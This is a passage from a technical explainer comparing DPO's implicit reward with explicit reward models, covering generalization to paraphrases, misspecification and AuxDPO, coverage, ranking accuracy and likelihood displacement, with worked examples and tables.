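Suppose a prompt asks whether a statement is true and each answer is one token. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.2, "no" 0.3 and "never" 0.1. A training step uses "yes" as the chosen answer and "no" as the rejected one. For the explicit model, let the inner product be 1 between an answer's representation and itself, 0.9 between answers that agree in meaning, and 0.2 between opposites. Leaving out the constant factors, the rewards change as follows:

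| Answer | In the training pair? | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | Chosen | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "sure" | No | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| "no" | Rejected | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| "never" | No | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The explicit reward model extends what it learned about "yes" and "no" to their synonyms. By contrast, the implicit reward of "sure" falls slightly, because its coefficient is −0.3 with "yes" and −0.2 with "no". The implicit reward of "never" falls by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the step about which of the two is better.

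With longer answers, the implicit reward can rank a paraphrase of the rejected answer above a paraphrase of the chosen one, which is worse than a tie. This can happen because the chosen and rejected answers have different wording before the decisive token, and a paraphrase's context may resemble only one of them. In a context like the chosen answer's, raising the probability of "yes" takes probability away from "sure", so the paraphrase of the chosen answer loses reward. In a context like the rejected answer's, lowering the probability of "no" frees up probability for "never", so the paraphrase of the rejected answer gains reward.

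This analysis also helps explain a remedy in *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, which removes the log-softmax, the step that converts the network's raw token scores into log-probabilities. With fixed representations, only the first term of $\rho$ would then remain, so a training step would still help tokens that match but would no longer hurt tokens that differ. The paper reports that the change improves the implicit reward model. However, a score built from raw token scores is no longer the log ratio for which the policy is optimal.

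### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues prove a theorem that formalizes the tie between "sure" and "never". It assumes that representations are fixed, that every training answer is one token long, and that both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly. It also assumes that training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate and that the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Each test answer is a single token that appears in no training answer.

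Under these conditions, both models eventually fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at 50% throughout training, however good the representations are. An unseen token's weights never change, because no training pair contains it. Its probability still changes as the probabilities of other tokens change, but the log-probability shifts by the same amount for all unseen tokens, so their implicit rewards stay equal.

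The explicit model can do much better because its weights converge in direction to the max-margin separator, the rule that divides chosen from rejected representations with the widest possible gap. After enough training, it correctly ranks every test pair that this rule ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the representations, so the theorem does not guarantee good accuracy if they are poorly organized.

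In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues argue that when there is only one action to choose, a policy should be as easy to learn as a reward, because each can be computed directly from the other. The theorem covers exactly this case, and there is still a difference. The lack of a gain on two-word summaries does not contradict the theorem, since most of the useful words may have appeared in the training pairs.

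The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. Real training also changes the representations, so an update on one token can affect others in ways the theorem doesn't cover. Implicit rewards can still generalize well to new prompts when the test answers repeat the training answers, as Im and Li proved under similar conditions.

### Agreement in other words

The clearest demonstration uses prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four chosen answers that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained each of four models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, twice on 80 prompts, once with an explicit reward and once with an implicit one.

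Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still got 100% right. The implicit models got about 2% right, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they had almost completely reversed the preference.

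The starting models' representations already separated agreement from disagreement. The max-margin rule, fitted to the original answers before any reward training, correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others. However, the experiment is an extreme case because it uses only eight distinct answers and 50 passes over the data. A model can therefore succeed by memorizing a few words, a simpler shortcut than any in real preference data.

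### Rewording versus a change of subject

A more realistic test separated two ways in which test data can differ from training data. A token-level shift changes the wording of answers but keeps their meaning, as paraphrase and translation do. A domain shift changes the subject, such as from chat to code. If implicit rewards depend too much on tokens, they should do worse than explicit models under token-level shifts, but not necessarily under domain shifts.

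They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, with three random seeds each. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers in the test pairs and translated them into French and Spanish. Math and code pairs from RewardBench, and pairs from a math dataset called RewardMATH, provided the domain shifts. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test pairs | Type of shift | Explicit | Implicit |
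|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| French | Token-level | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | Token-level | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench math | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The explicit models averaged 66.5% under token-level shifts, and the implicit ones averaged 60.2%. Under domain shifts, the implicit models scored higher, at 72.0% compared with 62.1% for the explicit models.

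These results support the theory less than the averages suggest. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy more. The implicit rewards were less accurate on reworded answers mainly because they were already less accurate on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues reply that an ordinary test set is close to a token-level shift, since its answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words. Both kinds of model had ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, so the implicit rewards' accuracy did fall more between training and test pairs. That larger drop could have other causes, though, and the paraphrase results alone do not show that token dependence is responsible.

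Training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH separated the explicit and implicit models much more sharply. Both scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench's math pairs, which now counted as a token-level shift, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The implicit models had done better on these pairs after training on chat. This is the strongest sign outside the agreement experiment that the implicit models had learned something specific to the wording of one dataset. But such small models probably don't check mathematics with 98.8% accuracy. The chosen and rejected solutions may also differ in style, in which case the explicit models succeeded by carrying a stylistic cue from one dataset to another.

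After math training, both kinds of model scored below 50% on chat, so those results are weak evidence about how the two compare there. On code, the implicit rewards scored 74.0% and the explicit ones 60.4%. The evidence that implicit rewards do better under domain shift therefore comes from RewardBench's code pairs and, after chat training, its math pairs. Razin and colleagues do not establish the reason for this advantage.

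Scoring individual tokens may help the implicit reward with code pairs that differ only by a bug. The shared tokens contribute almost equally to both scores, so the difference comes mostly from the few tokens that differ. Preference training may also make a policy assign even more probability to tokens that were already likely under the reference model. The log ratio would then penalize unlikely tokens, including many bugs, without any training on code. The same effects may have favored the implicit reward on RM-Bench, where the differences between answers are subtle. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

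Several variations help rule out other causes of the generalization gap. An explicit model that averages the representations at every token of the answer behaved like the standard one, so the gap does not come from using representations of unfinished answers. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward, in both training and scoring, did not close the gap.

The most informative variation gives the model a prompt and an answer, asks "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on UltraFeedback, this version scored 71.4% on the ordinary test pairs, 66.6% under token-level shifts and 61.6% under domain shifts, close to the explicit models on all three. Like the implicit reward, it relies on token probabilities, but it uses the probability of a verdict on the answer. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from scoring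 an answer by the probabilities of its own tokens.

### Comparison with the earlier finding

Lin and colleagues found that implicit rewards are, in general, less accurate than explicit reward models on unfamiliar data. Implicit rewards later did well on code and reasoning, which Lin and colleagues hardly tested. This difference in the types of distribution shift explains most of the disagreement.

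The test with new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts comes close to a token-level shift, although the new answers also differed in content, and the explicit model's lead there fits the later account. The move from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news is harder to classify. The change of subject makes it a domain shift, yet the explicit model still did better, so a change of subject does not reliably favor the implicit reward. Perhaps the qualities of a good summary stay much the same across subjects, so that a model benefits from recognizing them in new words.

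The two studies disagree more clearly about test pairs from the same source as the training data. Lin and colleagues found no overall difference there, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. Differences in training probably contributed. After tuning, Lin and colleagues trained the explicit model for one pass over the data and the DPO model for two. The explicit model's learning rate was five times higher, and $\beta$ was 0.03 for DPO. Razin and colleagues used the same learning rate for both models, a $\beta$ of 0.01 and five passes over a small dataset, and checked that both models fitted the training pairs about equally well.

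That design isolates the effect of the score's formula, but a model that fits 2,000 pairs almost perfectly may also have memorized their wording, so the gap may be larger than it would be after a short run on more data. Poorly chosen hyperparameters are a less likely cause, since other learning rates and values of $\beta$ produced the same pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The models also came from mostly different families, and no experiment has varied dataset size, number of passes and type of shift together.

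### Testing a model with paraphrases and translations

Anyone who can compute an implicit reward can test how much it depends on wording, given preference pairs with trusted labels and another language model to rewrite the answers.

1. Collect about 500 pairs from the training data and 500 held-out pairs from the same source. Leave out prompts for which the exact words matter, such as requests for a translation, a poem or a specific name.
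2. Have the other model paraphrase both answers in every pair, with instructions to keep the meaning and reuse as few words as possible. Make a second version by translating both answers into a language that the policy handles well. Rewriting only one answer would confuse the effect of new wording with the effect of the rewriter's style.
3. Read a sample of the rewrites. Razin and colleagues judged 39 of 40 paraphrases valid, and an automatic check of all 400 flagged nine as doubtful.
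4. Score the original and rewritten answers with the same policy, reference model and prompt, and compute reward accuracy for each version.
5. Count the pairs that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right.

The counts in the last step show whether a drop in accuracy could be due to chance. If 60 of 500 pairs change from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 7 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points.

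A drop in accuracy alone does not prove that the implicit reward generalizes poorly, because paraphrasing can also blur real differences in quality. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs provides a comparison, and it lost 6.5 points to paraphrasing in the experiment above. The most direct evidence comes from testing both models on the training pairs and their paraphrases. If both rank the original pairs almost perfectly and only the implicit reward fails on the paraphrases, it has probably learned particular words. Accuracy well below 50% would indicate the kind of reversal seen in the agreement experiment.

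A rougher check, which needs no labels, compares the typical size of the difference in implicit reward between an answer and its paraphrase with the typical margin between two different answers to the same prompt. If rewording an answer changes its score as much as replacing it with another answer does, the score is too sensitive to wording for ranking answers from an unfamiliar writer. Translations are unsuitable for this version of the check because a lower score for a French answer to an English question may be justified.

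## When training fits a different reward from the one behind the data

An implicit reward that relies on surface tokens becomes inaccurate on unfamiliar wording. Implicit rewards can also be wrong about the answers that raters compared, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. This happens under misspecification, when no setting of the policy's parameters expresses the reward behind the preferences. Gopalan and colleagues work out which reward DPO learns in that case.

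### DPO as a projection

Let $\mathcal{R}_\beta$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express. Suppose raters compare answers $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ a total of $n_{x,y,y'}$ times, and prefer $y$ with probability $p^*$. With unlimited data, the DPO loss on this pair equals the KL divergence between $p^*$ and the preference that the implicit reward implies, plus a term that the policy cannot change. Minimizing the whole loss therefore gives

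$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\beta} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big).$$

DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often raters compared it. If the true reward is in that set, the policy can fit every pair exactly and the weights don't matter. If it isn't, some pairs must fit badly, and the loss is lowest when those are pairs that raters seldom compared.

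### Three answers and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues construct an example with one prompt and three answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta=0$, so it gives each answer a probability of one third.

Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards of the three answers are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. Unless $\theta$ is zero, answer 3 ranks between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest. No value of $\theta$ ranks all three correctly.

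Now suppose that nearly all comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, so raters prefer answer 1 about 73% of the time, and DPO fits this by setting $\beta\theta$ to about 1. If $\beta$ is 10, $\theta$ is about 0.1. These are the resulting policies:

| Answer | True reward | Reference model | DPO | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 31.6% |
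| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Expected reward | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

DPO has made the best answer the least likely and lowered the expected reward. Its implicit reward correctly implies that 73% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 3, but it also implies that only 12% prefer answer 2 to answer 1, when in fact 73% do.

Two-stage training avoids this if its explicit reward model can express the rewards 2, 3 and 1. With unlimited data, even the rare comparisons are enough to determine all the gaps between these rewards. The second stage then chooses $\theta$ to maximize the expected reward of the policy's own answers minus the KL penalty, so the comparison counts no longer matter. The best $\theta$ is about −0.053. With an accurate reward model, this stage cannot lower the expected reward, because the reference model has no KL penalty and any other policy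 is chosen only if it raises the expected reward by at least as much as its penalty.

DPO's result depends on the mix of comparisons. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, DPO sets $\theta$ to −0.043, close to the two-stage solution. The reversal begins once comparisons of answers 1 and 3 exceed about 65% of the data, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs.

Reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal the fault. On comparisons of answers 1 and 3, DPO's implicit reward matches the raters' choice 73% of the time, the highest possible rate. The log ratio of the two-stage policy matches it only 27% of the time, even though that policy is better.

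### How AuxDPO changes the loss

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds an auxiliary variable $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each training answer. The loss then uses the margin

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r) + \delta(x,y_c) - \delta(x,y_r).$$

Without a constraint, the new variables could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that would leave the two-stage solution unchanged. Close to the reference model, this condition is

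$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] = 0,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how each parameter affects the answer's log-probability. In the three-answer example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so $\delta$ must be the same for answers 1 and 2. The policy alone then has to explain the gap between them, which gives a $\theta$ of −0.05. Setting $\delta$ to 1.5 for both answers and 0 for answer 3 explains the rest.

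This repairs the policy but not its implicit reward, which still ranks answer 3 above answer 1. The corrections also cannot be used to score new answers, because they exist only for answers in the training data.

For a language model, AuxDPO stores two extra numbers per preference pair and replaces the exact constraint with a penalty computed on each batch. When training a model with 8 billion parameters, it reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

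Llama 3.1 8B started at 25.4% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, though DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between the methods was smaller, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

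A second test measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage change from each starting model:

| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2 | +18.4 |

These gains do not prove that misspecification held DPO back. Two other DPO variants, IPO and DPOP, also beat DPO on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, scoring 31.7% and 32.6%. The experiments had no two-stage run for comparison, and the auxiliary variables might also help by absorbing noisy labels. More specific evidence comes from runs that trained only the last layer or a small adapter, where misspecification should be worst. Gopalan and colleagues report a significant advantage for AuxDPO in these runs. But AuxDPO also did better when every parameter was trainable, which suggests either that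 misspecification persists even then or that the method has some other benefit.

### Does the fault matter in large models?

The projection result holds for any $\beta$, but the analysis behind AuxDPO assumes that $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, where the implicit reward is almost linear in the policy's parameters. In practice, $\beta$ is often 0.1 or lower.

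The three-answer failure can occur even when $\beta$ is small, because the gaps between its implicit rewards are exactly linear in $\theta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO would give answer 1 a probability above 99.99%, while two-stage training would give answer 2 a probability above 99.99%. AuxDPO's guarantee is less robust. In a numerical version of the example with 50 comparisons of answers 1 and 3 and five of each of the other two pairs, the reported DPO solution matches a $\beta$ of 1. AuxDPO set $\theta$ to −0.50, for an expected reward of 2.20. The exact two-stage optimum at that $\beta$ is close to −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO moved the policy in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have.

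The effect of model size is harder to assess. Yang and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that there is only a small gap between what an overparameterized network can express and what it needs to express. Even billions of parameters are far fewer than the number of possible answers, but a preference dataset compares only a tiny fraction of those answers, and the models that Razin and colleagues trained ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly. A large, fully trainable model may therefore fit the compared pairs easily, in which case its errors come mainly from limited data and the way it generalizes. Misspecification is more likely with small adapters and with short training runs, which limit how far the policy can move.

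Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that DPO can do better or worse than two-stage training, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is too weak. They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using a version of DPO that labels fresh answers during training. Two-stage training did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and supplied a perfect reward model. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model.

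If the reward model can represent only the same rewards as the policy, the two methods should perform equally well. In the three-answer example, such a reward model would learn rewards of about 1, −1 and 0, and two-stage training would end at the same bad $\theta$ of 0.1. Two-stage training is safer only if its reward model can represent rewards that the policy's implicit reward cannot.

This is plausible because an explicit model only has to learn the reward of a finished answer, whereas the policy has to learn a value for every next token, which also depends on how the reference model would continue. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can also need more data. In their two-token task, the reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in reward gaps scales as $k\log d/n$ for a suitable explicit model and $d/n$ for DPO. With 1,000 features, 10 of them relevant,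 the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, explicit models gained an advantage over DPO as the number of pairs fell.

For larger models, Shi and colleagues cite published comparisons on Llama and Tülu 2 models where two-stage training with a good reward model beat DPO. These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of misspecification, since the policies being compared also learned from different answers. The evidence that misspecification matters is good for restricted models but still indirect for large models trained in full.

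### Answers the data never compares

A policy that can express every reward may still learn the wrong one if the data never compares some answers. In the first toy example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. If raters compare only A and B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. The best policy gives C a probability of 10%. A policy that gives C 99%, A 0.52% and B 0.48% has the same loss, but its expected reward is 0.015 instead of 1.38.

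Theorists describe this problem in terms of coverage. Global coverage means that no policy in the class can make any answer more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, without this condition, a policy can fit the compared answers accurately and still put probability on answers that the reference model never writes, which makes its KL divergence from that model infinite. Two-stage training has some protection because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises when probability moves to such answers, even if the reward model was never trained on them.

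Gopalan and colleagues reply that DPO training wouldn't necessarily find such a bad policy just because it exists. They also show that global coverage is not enough. In their three-answer example, no policy can make an answer more than three times as likely as the uniform reference model does, but DPO still learns the wrong reward.

Labeling fresh answers from the current policy improves coverage as training proceeds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) finds that, once there is enough data to learn at all, reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ multiplies the data needed by $1/\varepsilon^2$ with a fixed dataset but only by $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with fresh answers. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and about 5. But fresh answers do not make a policy more expressive. Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy class is too weak, DPO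 can do worse than two-stage training even with a carefully designed sampling scheme.

### The case for dropping the implicit reward

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) argues for dropping the log ratio. It proves that, under mild conditions, whenever DPO improves a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it makes the policy worse on some prompts where the reference model is already ideal.

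The reward margin DPO fits between two answers depends on how strongly raters prefer one of them, regardless of how likely the reference model already makes each. Suppose raters prefer one answer 73% of the time, and the reference model already makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, which matches their preference. DPO still fits a margin of 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, this multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 22,000.

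Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one that gives answers in proportion to raters' preferences. With rewards of 2, 3 and 1, it would give the three answers 24%, 67% and 9% of the time. That variety is attractive when several answers are good, but the policy is a poor target when answer 3 is wrong. The reward-maximizing goal that DPO shares with two-stage training favors the best answer more strongly as $\beta$ falls.

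Their alternative, EXPO, comes in two versions. One adds a penalty for departing from the reference model to the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big).$$

The second version pulls the preferences implied by the policy's probabilities towards a weighted average of the raters' preferences and those implied by the reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate to 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO. The raw win rates were almost identical, at 14.64% and 14.62%. On Anthropic's dialogues, both versions also produced somewhat more varied answers than DPO.

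EXPO does not remove misspecification. The loss above is the DPO loss with $\beta$ set to 1 and no reference model, so the policy's log-probability serves as the reward. In the three-answer example, where the reference model is uniform, this loss leads to the same reversal as DPO unless the added penalty prevents it. Dropping the log ratio changes the training target, but a policy with too few parameters still cannot reach it.

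### Signs to check in practice

1. Compare fresh answers from the policy and the reference model, using trusted raters. If the policy loses even though its training loss fell, misspecification or poor coverage may be responsible.
2. Measure reward accuracy on the training pairs. If it stays well below the limit set by disagreement among raters, even after longer training and with other learning rates, the policy may be unable to express their preferences.
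3. Break down held-out accuracy by type of comparison, such as subject or the models that wrote the answers. High accuracy on common types and accuracy below 50% on rare ones is the pattern in the three-answer example. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs helps to show whether the rare types are just harder.
4. Retrain on the same labels with more weight on the rare types. If the ranking of held-out answers changes much more than it does between random seeds, the learned reward depends heavily on the mix of comparisons.
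5. Train more of the network, for example by replacing a small adapter with full fine-tuning. A large gain in accuracy on the training pairs suggests that the adapter was too restrictive.
6. Compare log ratios on the policy's own samples with those on the training answers. Samples from the policy tend to have positive log ratios anyway, but very large ones on answers unlike any in the data suggest that probability has moved to places where no rater has checked the reward.

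## Comparing the score with what the policy writes

An implicit reward can rank answers exactly as raters do and still be a poor forecast of what the policy writes. The Hamiltonian cycle test was an extreme case, in which a policy with a nearly perfect score never produced a correct answer. Ordinary preference pairs can have the same gap, because the score measures how much training changed an answer's probability, while behavior also depends on how probable the answer was to begin with. Here is a pair with a $\beta$ of 0.1:

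| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −60 | −58 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −55 | −5 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.7, which implies that 67% of raters prefer the chosen answer. Training made the chosen answer about 7 times as likely and cut the probability of the rejected one by a factor of about 148. But the rejected answer was about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, and it is still about 20 times as likely under the policy.

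The pair therefore counts as correct under reward accuracy but incorrect under ranking accuracy, which compares the policy's own probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because people sample answers from the policy, not from the log ratio. Ranking accuracy is still an indirect measure of behavior. This policy would write the rejected answer word for word less than once in $10^{23}$ attempts, so users will almost certainly never see either answer. They notice whether the policy writes answers of that kind, and these two probabilities aren't enough to determine that.

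### Ranking accuracy in released models

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on several preference datasets and found that released chat models generally scored below 60%. On validation pairs from a dataset called AlpacaFarm, four of these models had the following accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Total probability | Ideal | Average per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
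| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

Ranking answers by total probability is less accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. This is partly because raters tend to choose longer answers, and every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Dividing by length removes this handicap but leaves accuracy only slightly above 50%.

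The ideal is the accuracy of a policy that training has optimized perfectly, on labels that reflect the true share $\alpha$ of raters who prefer the chosen answer. For such a policy,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

and the ranking is correct if this ratio exceeds 1. In the worked pair, the reference ratio is $e^{-10}$ and $1/\beta$ is 10, so the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly only if more than 73% of raters prefer the chosen answer. If 80% do, it favors the chosen answer by about 48 to 1. If 67% do, the ideal policy is the one in the table, and its wrong ranking is exactly what the training objective asks for.

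The ideals in the table are medians over a range of $\beta$ values. When raters are unanimous, $\alpha$ is 1, which would make the ratio infinite, so Chen and colleagues replaced it with a number slightly below 1. The closer that number is to 1, the higher the ideal. If a larger panel of raters would have disagreed more often, the gap between 42% and 99% therefore overstates how far training fell short.

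Accuracy also depends on the choice of pairs. On RewardBench, most of the DPO models that Lambert and colleagues scored by the policy's probability alone stayed well above chance. Many RewardBench pairs include a clearly wrong answer, whereas AlpacaFarm's pairs often contain two plausible answers.

### Why training rarely reverses a ranking

Let $c$ be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus its log-probability for the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the worked example, $c$ is 10. The loss starts at 0.69, is 0.40 in the table, and has to fall to 0.31 for the policy to rank the pair correctly.

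Many real pairs are much harder. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 47, about one standard deviation in the data that Yang and colleagues analyzed, the loss has to fall to 0.009, which means fitting a preference of more than 99%. By then the pair's weight is below 0.01, so it contributes almost nothing to training.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues, with three random seeds each, to see how often rankings reverse in practice. In the one Pythia run they report in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly by the time the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point. Margins had grown steadily, but mostly on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The hardest pairs to correct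 were much longer than the easy ones, as the theorem would predict, since gaps in total probability tend to grow with length.

Meng and colleagues found much the same with average log-probabilities. After DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs, which was one of their reasons for fitting that average directly in SimPO. *FocalPO* (2025) instead shifts weight in training towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly. This makes sense if training can't correct most of the wrongly ranked pairs, but it also puts less weight on some of the pairs where the labels disagree most with the starting model.

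### Better rankings, worse answers

Higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model through one epoch of DPO, comparing its ranking accuracy with its win rate on 500 prompts, as judged by GPT-4. Both rose at first. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference model's part of the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together when the reference model had more influence and diverged when it had less. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing margins too much damages the general writing ability a model acquires in pretraining.

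Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, for two reasons. The first is poor coverage, since the loss ignores answers that appear in no recorded pair. Training on fresh answers fixes this. The second reason remains even then, because predicting preferences accurately is a different task from writing preferred answers. If a policy always writes the same excellent answer, the two answers in each fresh pair are identical, so there is no preference to predict and the loss stays at 0.69. A policy that mixes good and bad answers can have a lower loss if its margins match the raters' preferences.

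They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. Switching to two-stage training does not remove the need to measure win rate. In their experiments, it also fell well short of the win rates that theory predicted, apparently because it is hard to optimize.

Another cause of the mismatch is that a policy generates early tokens before later ones, but the DPO loss depends only on each answer's total score. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two explanations of solar panels, one sensible and one about "mystical energy", that begin with the same words. The whole answers can have very different scores even though their openings score about the same. The paper's remedy, POET, cuts the longer answer in each training pair to the length of the shorter one, which gives early tokens more influence.

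POET raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 16.9% to 28.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For a Llama 3 model already trained to follow instructions, it raised the win rate from 65.9% to 70.4% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 36.3% to 29.1%. POET's cut also makes the two responses in each pair equally long, and all the DPO models trained this way wrote shorter answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from weaker length bias rather than better openings.

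### Why chosen answers lose probability

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen answers often falls along with that of the rejected ones. Part of the explanation is an identity for the average score of the reference model's own answers to a prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = -\beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The earlier identity has a counterpart for the policy's own answers. Once the policy differs from the reference model, the reference model's answers score below zero on average and the policy's answers score above zero. In the first toy example, with answers A, B and C, these averages are −0.24 and 0.23. Training on random labels would produce the same signs, so the signs are not evidence of quality.

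In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues use the new identity to explain the falling probabilities. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers. Those answers then resemble samples from that model, so their average score has to fall as the policy moves away from it. On Reddit summaries, the scores of chosen answers fell after such fine-tuning but stayed above zero without it.

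Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared this fall in the average score of chosen answers with the quality of the summaries. As the score fell, win rates first improved and later declined, so a moderate fall is a normal part of successful training. The effect on quality depends on which answers gain the probability that the chosen answers lose, and the identity does not determine this.

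### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen answers while the training loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

Their simplest experiment trained a model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen and rejected answers were one token each. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

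| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "Yes" |
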